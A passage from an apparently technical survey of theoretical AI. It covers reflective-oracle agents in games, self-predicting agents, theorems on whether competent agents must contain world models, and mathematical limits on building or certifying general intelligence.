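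Leike and colleagues consider the class of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute, which includes every computable environment. They show that the mixture of all the environments in the class, completed by the oracle, is itself in the class, and that a program with the oracle can act optimally in any of these environments. To compare two actions worth 0.7 and 0.5, the program constructs a second program that outputs 1 with probability $(0.7-0.5+1)/2=0.6$ and uses the oracle to check whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If two actions are exactly tied, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then optimal.

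A Bayesian agent with beliefs over this class therefore belongs to an environment in the class. When two such agents interact, each has a grain of truth about the other.

### How such agents play

In a game, each agent's environment consists of the rules together with the other agents. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the earlier results, and together the two papers prove the following:

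| Agents | What they know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The game and each other's policies | A Nash equilibrium exists that they can compute with the oracle |
| Bayesian | The repeated game, but not the other policies | Play approaches an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium |
| Bayesian | Neither | Play may never approach one |
| Thompson sampling | Neither | The chance that each policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response goes to 1 |

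The result in the second row is new in the later paper. It assumes that players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues construct a mixture of all the oracle-computable policies that is itself an oracle-computable policy, and each player uses this mixture as its belief about every opponent. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies.

Matching pennies shows why this is surprising. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players toss fair coins. A Bayesian player has no need to randomise, since it can always pick the side it thinks is better. But an opponent whose prior contains a grain of truth would learn any pattern and exploit it. If the players care mostly about the next round, they end up almost indifferent between the sides and play nearly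 at random.

This is possible despite earlier theorems that seemed to rule it out. John Nachbar proved that no class of policies can satisfy four natural conditions at once. The oracle's class violates one of them, which requires each random policy to have a deterministic counterpart in the class that only picks actions the random policy is reasonably likely to take. The class contains a random policy that at step $t$ does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the $t$-th program, so every deterministic policy in the class eventually picks an action that this random policy never takes.

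Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that small random changes to the payoffs make exact ties vanish, so rational players stop randomising. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the class is countable and so can't include arbitrary real-valued changes. They add that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to create exact ties. The reply is sound within the theory, but it gives less reason to expect real players to randomise, because no oracle adjusts their beliefs.

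The third row fails because of dogmatic priors, under which an agent believes that any deviation from some fixed policy will bring it reward 0 forever. In Leike and colleagues' example, one player repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing its policy, but neither does because of its prior. Such priors are possible because neither player knows that the game is matching pennies.

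Thompson sampling explores enough to overcome this. Its expected shortfall from the optimum goes to zero in every environment in the class, which includes each agent's own environment, so each agent comes to play nearly a best response. The agents' policies may still be poor for situations that never arise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that two such agents won't necessarily learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

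### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that can predict agents as capable as itself can also predict itself. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023, predicts its own future actions instead of searching through possible plans. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming its later actions will follow that prediction.

The two levers from the discussion of AIXI show the difference. With five steps left, trying the uncertain lever was worth 2.6 and ignoring it was worth 2.5. Suppose an agent predicts that, even after finding that the uncertain lever pays 1, it would pull it only half the time. Finding a lever that pays 1 is then worth $1+4\times0.75=4$ instead of 5, so trying the uncertain lever is worth $0.2\times4+0.8\times2=2.4$. If the agent predicts that it would otherwise stay with the safe lever, ignoring the uncertain one is still worth 2.5.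 The agent therefore stays with the safe lever, because it expects to make too little use of what it might discover.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's. They assumed that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class of policies it uses to predict itself, but gave no example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the oracle-computable policies form such a class. The convergence argument also needs a technical condition on how the agent behaves in situations it doesn't normally reach, and nobody has shown that any class satisfies it.

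*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and others, extends self-prediction to settings with several agents. Each agent holds beliefs about whole universes, which include the agent itself as well as its surroundings, so its own action can be evidence about what others will do.

Suppose an agent in a single prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above, thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $c$. If it treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's, its expected payoff is $3c$ from cooperating and $c+5(1-c)$ from defecting, so it cooperates when $c$ is above 5/7. Against an exact copy, $c=1$, so cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 1. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news. Under causal decision theory, the agent defects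 even against a copy, because its choice has no effect on the other player's and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The cooperative result therefore depends on accepting the evidential view, which philosophers dispute.

The universal prior favors such beliefs. Two unrelated agents with programs of 1,000 bits take about 2,000 bits to describe, while two copies of one program take little more than 1,000. Universes with similar agents therefore have higher prior probability, although observations can outweigh the difference.

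The main result about how the agents play assumes a grain of truth, which a construction with reflective oracles provides. Under this assumption, the agents converge to what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is nearly the best response according to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium in one respect, because an agent may be wrong about what would happen if it took an action it never takes.

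### What remains uncomputable

No reflective oracle is computable. Its random answers prevent a contradiction when programs consult it, but not if a program could calculate its probabilities. Suppose an ordinary program could compute every one of these probabilities to within 1/3. Another program could then use that calculation to find the oracle's likelier answer to the question about itself, and always output the opposite. Its output would be certain, so the oracle would have to give the matching answer with certainty. But the program would have calculated that answer and output its opposite, which is a contradiction.

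However, Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit computable. A program can approximate one by assigning rough answers to the first few questions and running the programs they refer to for a few steps. If it finds a contradiction, it backtracks. Otherwise, it adds more questions, more steps and finer probabilities. If the game and the Thompson sampler's prior are computable, the optimal policies in the first row of the table and the Thompson sampling policies in the last row are also limit computable. No finite automaton in the Game of Life could consult the exact oracle.

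The agents also have to share one oracle, since two oracles may break ties differently or fill in different outputs for programs that never finish. People reason about what others think they are thinking, and they stop because they run out of time. A reflective oracle is one model of how this reasoning ends, but two strangers have no obvious reason to end it in the same way. Wyeth and colleagues consider the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify. They suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

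## What a competent agent must know about its environment

AIXI, Thompson sampling and the agents that consult a reflective oracle use explicit models of their environments by design. An agent with an accurate model and enough computing time can find a good action for any goal by predicting the result of each option, but a model may not be necessary for good behaviour. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a robot can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without any internal representation.

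### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seemed to prove the opposite view. A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat does for a room. The paper's theorem states that the most successful and simplest regulator of a system must be isomorphic to it, meaning that their structures match. Conant and Ashby concluded that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate efficiently for survival.

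The proof supports a weaker conclusion. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system with a fixed action. Conant and Ashby interpret this assignment of actions to states as a model, but the action may be the same for every state. Suppose a regulator has to keep the water in a tank at a constant level, using a valve that connects the tank to a river. It can do this perfectly by keeping the valve shut. That policy would work for any river, so it contains no information about this particular river.

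### Agents that can pursue many goals

To avoid this problem, Richens and colleagues consider agents that are good at many goals, including some for which the best action depends on how the environment works. The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent sees the state. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and these probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, so it cannot be trapped. A world model is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities with a stated limit on their error.

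Richens and colleagues state goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, instead of with a reward. A sub-goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A composite goal joins several sequential goals with "or." In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out every step of a repair with the right result or eventually find an engineer and report the fault.

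The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses each action based on the history and its goal. It has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of that depth or less, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. For example, if the best policy would succeed with probability 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.25, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.6. The agent must be deterministic, but the definition doesn't otherwise restrict how it works or how it was trained.

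Theorem 1 states that anyone with access to such a policy can use it to estimate every transition probability. If the true probability is $p$, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}\;p\,(1-p)}\,.$$

For a transition probability of 0.3 and a depth of 100, the error is at most about 0.065 if $\delta=0$ and 0.092 if $\delta=0.5$. For any $\delta$ below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth grows. With $\delta=0.99$, the bound falls to 0.01 at a depth of about 420,000.

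The bound is weak for rare events. If the transition probability is 0.001, the bound at a depth of 100 and $\delta=0$ allows an error of up to 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with limited depth, may not need to know about some unlikely transitions.

### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose that pulling a lever in a certain room opens a hatch with probability 0.3. An experimenter who doesn't know this number gives the agent a goal with two options. It can step left and then pull the lever ten times, with the hatch opening at most $k$ times. Or it can step right and then pull the lever ten times, with the hatch opening more than $k$ times. Its first step is therefore a bet on how often the hatch will open. The experimenter repeats the question for each value of $k$:

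| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Bet if $\delta=0$ | Bet if $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | More | More |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | More | More |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | More | Either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | At most | Either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | At most | At most |

An optimal agent switches its bet at $k=3$, and dividing by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with $\delta=0.5$ may choose an option half as likely to succeed as the other, so it may switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. With more tries, the fraction of openings varies less, so the range of possible estimates narrows. Each try uses two sub-goals, one to return to the lever and pull it, and one for the result. Ten tries plus the first step make a goal of depth 21.

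These chances depend only on the hatch, because the agent can always get back to the lever and has no deadline. In an environment with traps, the agent's choice might also depend on the dangers of the walk back.

The result depends mainly on when the agent has to bet. If the agent could practise with the lever before its first step, it could estimate the probability by counting and would need no earlier knowledge of the hatch. The theorem therefore covers agents that are competent from their first action, not agents that learn about the environment after receiving a goal. Richens and colleagues suggest that natural agents may face tasks that require this immediate competence when a failed attempt could kill them.

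The proof requires an agent to be competent at only a small part of the goal family, about one composite goal for each threshold. But these goals are restated questions about transition probabilities. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that this class of goals feels unnatural.

### One-step goals and single rewards

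Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that an agent doesn't need a world model if all its goals concern the very next state. Suppose either of two buttons may light a lamp, and an optimal agent presses the left one when its goal is to have the lamp lit at the next step. The left button must then be at least as likely to work as the right one. But both might work 1 percent of the time, or both 99 percent of the time, so we can't infer a limit on either probability from the choice. The proof generalises this example to environments in which all actions have the same effects, so that every policy is optimal for immediate goals, whatever the transition probabilities are.

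The agent's choice still rules out every environment in which the right button is better. Harwood and colleagues measure how much information an optimal policy gives about the environment when the agent maximises a single reward over time. If an observer starts with a uniform prior over all possible transition probabilities and then learns which policy is optimal, the observer gains exactly $S\log_2 A$ bits, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the number of actions.

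The proof uses the symmetry among the $A^S$ deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state alone. Relabelling the actions turns any environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore leaves a fraction $1/A^S$ of the possible environments. The reward must differ between at least two states, since otherwise every policy is optimal.

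An environment with 20 states and five actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, but the observer gains only about 46 bits, far too few to describe them accurately. An agent that does one job perfectly may therefore reveal very little about its environment.

### A test with a known answer

Richens and colleagues tested how well a world model could be recovered in random environments of this size, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using a simplified set of goals.

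| Goal depth | Average error after 500 steps of training | Average error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

More training reduced the error considerably, but increasing the depth beyond 50 made little difference. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' limited knowledge. With 20 states and five actions, an agent that takes 10,000 steps observes each combination 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

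Every agent failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about these agents. The estimates were still good when the agents' average failure rate was low. But each agent planned with an explicit model learned from its data. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent known to have one, but it doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

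### Agents that randomise

Theorem 1 assumes a deterministic agent. If $\delta$ were 0.5, an agent that randomises could hide all its knowledge of the hatch by tossing a coin for every bet. It would still succeed with probability 1/2, which is always at least half the best possible probability.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that recovery still works for any $\delta$ below 0.5. The experimenter looks for the value of $k$ at which the agent begins to favour the other option. But the guarantee is weaker. For a probability of 0.3 and 50 tries, the bound rises from 0.065 to 0.106 if $\delta=0$, and from 0.084 to 0.167 if $\delta=0.4$. Part of this increase comes from the inequalities in the proof, since an optimal agent can randomise only when its options are tied.

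Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. The experimenter asks it to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the hatch, two openings in a row have probability 0.09, while ten failures in a row have probability 0.028, so an optimal agent bets on the openings. Three openings in a row have probability 0.027, so when the choice is between three openings and ten failures, it bets on the failures. From these two answers, the experimenter can infer that the unknown probability is between about 0.245 and 0.302. The error falls roughly as $1/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

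The drawback is that long runs almost never happen. To get a more precise answer, the experimenter might compare 30 openings in a row with 100 failures in a row, each with a probability below one in a quadrillion. The theorem requires the agent to choose well between them, but nobody could check this by watching the agent succeed. The original proof avoids this problem because one of its two options always has a probability of at least 1/2.

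### Agents that can't see the state

Cifuentes proves the same bound for partially observable environments, even if every state looks identical to the agent. The bound still holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first step, the agent can move at random, and with probability 1 it will eventually pull the lever ten times. It only needs to know the hatch's probability to place the right bet, not its own location or whether it has succeeded.

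Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead of states. When every state looks the same, the agent can pursue such goals without knowing any transition probabilities. The result might also fail if slower success counted for less, because random movement would no longer be optimal.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes this second approach and asks agents to predict what they will observe. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether the result will occur. One such bet shows only whether the result's probability is above or below 50 percent, because the agent bets the same way at 60 percent and at 90 percent. To learn more, the experimenter offers a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the test to a lottery with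 a 55 percent chance but not to one with a 65 percent chance, the result's probability lies between them. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an optimal agent, the estimate is within 5 percentage points of the true probability. These bets reveal what the agent can predict about its observations, but those predictions may not determine the hidden states.

Nayebi also proves a theorem about memory. Suppose a robot has watched someone put a key in one of two drawers, and both drawers are now shut. A bet that the key is on the left wins with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after the other. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet with the same probabilities in both. It then wins half the time on average, when it could win 90 percent of the time, so its regret is $1-0.5/0.9\approx0.44$ as a fraction of the best value. A robot with an average regret of 0.04 on such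 pairs can have the same memory for both histories in at most about 9 percent of them. The theorem is directly about the agent's internal state, but it requires only that the robot's memory differ between the two histories, which could take a single bit.

### Good performance on average

Nayebi's theorems require low regret only on average, and they allow agents to randomise. For fully observed environments, Nayebi averages over lever-style goals for every combination of state, action, outcome and threshold. If the average regret is $\bar\delta$ and each goal involves $N$ tries, one version of the bound on the average error is

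$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt N}+1.5\,\bar\delta,$$

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. An average regret of 0.02 therefore leaves room for an error of 0.03, however many tries there are. Under the stricter assumption of Richens and colleagues, longer goals eventually remove the error completely. An agent that is good only on average may know almost nothing about a few transitions, as long as they make up a small share of the test. This weaker assumption is also closer to the experiment, in which agents failed at some goals but did well on average.

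### Adapting to a changed environment

Unlike the theorems above, which vary the goals in a fixed environment, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the goal fixed and varies the environment. It describes the environment as a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its causes. The agent learns what has changed and then makes one decision, which doesn't affect the environment.

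"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent decides optimally after every change to individual variables, and after every random mixture of such changes, its decisions are enough to identify the causal network of all the variables that influence its utility. The theorem holds for almost all decision tasks of the kind the paper considers, and the exceptions require finely tuned parameters.

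This proof also relies on a switching point. Suppose the agent has to guess whether a valve is open, and the valve is normally open with probability 0.7. If someone shuts it with probability $q$ before the guess, it is open with probability $0.7(1-q)$. The agent should switch its guess to "shut" when $q$ passes 2/7. An observer who sees the switch at 2/7 can work backwards to 0.7. Similar experiments on several variables show which ones affect which.

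If the agent has small regret after every change, the errors in the recovered network grow in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal network is enough to find low-regret decisions.

Correlations alone would not be enough. Suppose a doctor knows that infection and fever usually occur together, and moves to a ward where every patient has taken a drug that lowers fever. A normal temperature there no longer suggests that a patient is free of infection. To allow for this, the doctor needs to know that infection causes fever.

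Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two parts, one of which influences the other within a single time step. The transition probabilities can be the same whichever part influences the other. An agent that doesn't know the direction of influence can then plan perfectly for every goal, but it couldn't predict what would happen if someone changed one part directly.

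Nayebi proves that even exact probabilities for the effects of actions (transition probabilities) generally don't determine counterfactuals, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two medicines each cure half of all patients. They may cure the same half, or each may cure exactly the patients the other fails to cure. A patient who recovered with one medicine would also have recovered with the other in the first case, but not in the second. Both cases have the same transition probabilities and the same optimal policies, so no test of the agent's competence at these goals can distinguish them.

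### Whether the agent itself has a model

An observer may be able to recover information from a policy even if the agent does not represent or use that information internally. Richens and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but does not show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

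A lookup table shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a table lists the right first step for every lever goal and contains nothing else. The entries switch at $k=3$, so an experimenter can divide 3 by ten and learn that the hatch opens with probability 0.3. But the experimenter does this calculation, and no part of the table predicts the hatch. The experimenter also relies on the table being correct. A table filled in at random might switch somewhere too, but the position of the switch would give no information about the hatch.

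The same is true of the measure used by Harwood and colleagues. In the environment with 20 states and five actions, a policy that always takes the first action is optimal for as large a share of environments as any other policy. Learning that it is optimal therefore provides the same 46 bits, even though a device can follow it without any internal record of its environment.

A goal-conditioned agent can't be quite so simple, because it must give different answers for different goals. Richens and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable neural network must encode a world model in its activations, the internal signals from which it computes its actions. This follows if "encode" means that an observer could recover the model from the activations, but the lookup table also encodes a model in that sense. They also consider agents that act almost optimally according to their own model. The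 same procedure recovers that model, but the argument assumes that the agent has one.

The theorem gives more support to a claim about learning. If the data available for filling in the table or training the network can't determine the transition probabilities, no training method can guarantee competence at all these goals from the first step. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. That is right if "model-free" means that the policy contains no information about these probabilities. But researchers also use the term for training methods that adjust a policy directly without building a separate model, and the theorem doesn't rule these out as long as they put the same information into the policy.

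To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to examine and change its internal state. Richens and Everitt describe a study of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered position. This is evidence that the network used the representation, and the recovery theorems can't provide evidence of use. However, the study concerns a representation of the current board, while the theorems concern how the environment changes from one state to the next. Richens and colleagues add that such methods usually need some supervision, which can make it unclear whether the model is in the agent or in the tool used to read it.

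## Limits on building and certifying general intelligence

The theorems about world models assume a competent agent. They don't show that anyone could build or recognise one. Several researchers have argued that there are mathematical limits on doing either. Their arguments concern how complex a general learner has to be, how long it takes to produce one from data, and whether any procedure can determine that a program is one.

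### General predictors can't be simple

Since every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, Legg asks how complex a predictor must be to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Let $C_n$ be the set of sequences that some program of at most $n$ bits generates, and let $P_n$ be the set of predictors that learn every sequence in $C_n$.

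A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. If a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, its complexity is about a million, but a predictor that always outputs 0 makes no mistakes after the random part. Learning every sequence in $C_n$ is much harder. Legg proves that

$$n-c\;\le\;\min_{p\in P_n}K(p)\;\le\;n+2\log_2(n+1)+c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants that don't depend on $n$. For $n=1{,}000$, the logarithmic term adds about 20 bits.

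For any predictor $p$ in $P_n$, the lower bound follows from the sequence that contradicts every prediction $p$ makes. A program can generate this sequence by running $p$ and reversing each prediction, so the sequence's complexity is at most $K(p)+c$. But $p$ doesn't learn the sequence, so the sequence isn't in $C_n$ and its complexity is above $n$. Therefore $K(p)$ is above $n-c$.

For the upper bound, Legg constructs a predictor that runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of these programs stop producing bits, and the predictor can't tell them from slow ones. Legg therefore builds in the number $h$ of programs that generate infinite sequences. After seeing $k$ bits, the predictor waits until $h$ programs have each produced $k+1$ bits, then copies the next bit from the first one that matches. Once $k is large, only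 the programs that generate infinite sequences produce $k+1$ bits, and the observed bits are enough to identify the right sequence. Since $h$ is less than $2^{n+1}$, storing it takes $n+1$ bits and a small overhead.

No program can calculate $h$ for every $n$. If one could, a predictor would need to store only $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and this would violate the lower bound. The construction therefore shows that a suitable predictor exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

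The lower bound depends on sequences that take extremely long to compute. Legg proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the $n$th bit within $2^n$ steps for all large enough $n$. After seeing $n$ bits, this predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts the next bit of the first one whose output matches the sequence so far. By bit 100, the limit of $2^n$ steps is above $10^{30}$, and an even faster-growing limit such as $2^{2^n}$ would also work. In practice, nobody could compute a sequence that defeats all such predictors.

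After 100 bits, the short predictor may need over $10^{60}$ steps to make its next prediction. But if the world produces its observations in a reasonable time, keeping the predictor short isn't the obstacle to general prediction. Legg recognises that limiting only the time for generating a sequence makes the problem trivial, and suggests limiting the predictors as well.

### Predictors that nobody can prove to be general

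Legg also proves that, for large $n$, a formal system can't identify any member of $P_n$. Given a consistent system that can express statements of the form "$p$ is in $P_n$," a program can search through the system's proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement, and then print the predictor $p$. If the axioms and the search code take 1,000 bits, and $n$ is one million, which takes about 30 more bits to store, the whole program has about 1,030 bits.

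If the search succeeded, this program would print a predictor with a complexity of at most about 1,030 bits. But every predictor in $P_n$ has a complexity of nearly a million bits, so the search never succeeds, even though infinitely many statements of this kind are true. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems the problem begins when $n$ is around 1,000.

Legg infers that the development of very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. But the theorem limits proofs of only one very demanding property, and Legg himself proves that a predictor learns every sequence whose bits take fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. He extends both limits to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict its rewards. The extension is direct for environments that reward each correctly predicted bit, but weaker for environments where an agent can act well while knowing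 very little.

### The cost of learning human-like behaviour

Legg gives the learner unlimited time and data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that nobody can produce human-like behaviour by learning from human data in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits. Out of a finite set $B$ of possible behaviours, people might show any of those in a smaller set $B_s$. The engineer can draw pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution $\mathcal D$, and has to find a program $A$ of at most $K$ bits with

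$$P\left(A(s)\in B_s\right)-\beta\;\ge\;\varepsilon(n).$$

Here $s$ is a new situation drawn from $\mathcal D$, and $\beta$ is the success rate of picking a behaviour from $B$ at random. The method must find such a program with probability at least $\delta(n)$. Both $\varepsilon(n)$ and $\delta(n)$ can be small, but for large $n$ each must be at least $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Suppose people might show 5 of 100 possible behaviours in each situation. Random choice then succeeds 5 percent of the time. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon(n)=1/n$, the program needs to succeed only 5.1 percent of the time.

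Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, they relate it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the input is a number $k$ and a source of random pairs, each consisting of an $n$-bit string and a single bit. One of two statements is guaranteed to be true:

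1. Some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always predicts the single bit from the string.
2. No program of at most $k$ bits predicts it with probability above $\tfrac12+2^{-n^{1-c}}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to decide which case holds. With $c=1/2$ and $n=10{,}000$, the advantage over guessing in the second case is at most $2^{-100}$. Hirahara proved in 2022 that the task is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different. A fast method for it would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a program can check quickly.

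The reduction uses a learner for AI-by-Learning to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the learner pairs from the source, with $K=k$, as if the strings were situations and the bits were human behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on new pairs.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if this program does clearly better than guessing, and "chance" otherwise.

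If a perfect program exists, running the learner repeatedly will very likely produce a program that beats guessing. When each run succeeds with probability 1/100, for example, 500 runs include at least one success about 99 percent of the time. If no short program beats guessing, the learner can't find one. All the other steps are fast, so a fast learner would give a fast randomised method for an NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the intractability of AI-by-Learning depends on this assumption.

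Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that today's impressive systems are "decoys." They also reject the idea of learning each mental capacity separately. If engineers could quickly learn the parts and combine them, they would have a fast method for the whole, which their argument rules out.

### Whether human behaviour is a hard case

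The learner in the reduction must work for any distribution that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that a learner of human behaviour must work for only one. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the images people see have regular patterns. A method that exploits this structure might fail on the pairs in the reduction, in which case it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

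Guerzhoy supports the objection by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. No step of the proof changes, so it would also show that learning these labels is intractable, yet a neural network learned to classify the photographs in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while intractability concerns what happens as situations become more complex. This answer doesn't work for Guerzhoy's other example, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above a given level, because that is easy to learn for images of any size.

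A problem that is hard in general often has easy special cases. For example, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once is NP-hard, but it is easy if each condition involves at most two variables.

Encryption gives an example of a hard distribution. Suppose the "behaviour" in each situation is one bit of the situation's encryption under a secret key. A short program containing the key predicts every bit, but if the encryption is secure, no fast learner without the key can do noticeably better than guessing. The theorem requires the learner to handle distributions like this one, but nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles them.

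The proof restricts $\mathcal D$ to distributions that a fast program can sample from, and Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij treats this restriction as significant. The restriction excludes little, because a fast program that contains the key can produce the encrypted data. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) describes the distributions that programs can sample from as a far wider range than the computable ones. He argues that machine learning models manage complex data better by concentrating on computable distributions.

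A defender of the proof could look for hard cases within human behaviour. People can follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so their behaviour may include the output of almost any program. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easier if the data include the written intermediate steps. Without them, the task may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret pad. Other people couldn't predict those messages either, so a machine that failed to predict them wouldn't thereby fall short of a human.

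The limit on program length, $K$, also matters. Van Rooij and colleagues allow the engineer to raise $K$ by buying more memory, and the theorem then applies to the new limit. But this shows only that for each limit some distributions are hard, not that human behaviour stays hard as $K$ grows.

Van Rooij and colleagues give the engineer ideal conditions, so they say their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. Guerzhoy replies that it isn't a lower bound, because allowing arbitrary distributions may make the engineer's problem harder than the real one. This objection is sound, since the proof, like the no-free-lunch theorem, covers a whole family of problems and doesn't show how hard any particular one is. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning from human data will succeed, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-like AI inevitable.

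### No procedure recognises every competent program

However engineers produce an agent program, they will want to know whether it is competent. Ideally, a checker would read the program's text and always give the right answer. No such checker exists, even for the simple environment that rewards an agent for copying the bit it sees. Count a program as competent if it copies every bit, and suppose that some checker $C$ always decides this correctly. For any program $q$ and input $x$, a programmer could then write an agent that works as follows:

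1. Before its first action, it runs $q$ on $x$.
2. If $q$ stops, it copies every bit from then on.

The environment waits while the agent computes. The agent is therefore competent if $q$ stops, and it never acts if $q$ runs forever. The programmer would find out whether $q$ stops on $x$ by applying $C$ to the agent. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so $C$ can't exist.

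The same argument works for any standard that depends only on behaviour, as long as some program meets it and a program that never acts doesn't. Rice's theorem (1953) generalises the argument to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) class this theorem among the limits of deduction and conclude that such limits rule out guarantees of complete security. That conclusion is too strong for individual programs, since one can prove that a three-line copying program copies its input. A checker that may answer "don't know" can also be right every time it gives a verdict.

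### Majumdar's relative definition of general intelligence

Copying bits is a narrow skill. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines general intelligence as a relation between an agent $A$ and four other things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution $\mu$ over them, a score $\Pi$ between 0 and 1, and a resource budget $B$. The budget limits computation, memory, samples, time and the use of outside tools. An agent qualifies if it satisfies nine axioms, the first of which is breadth:

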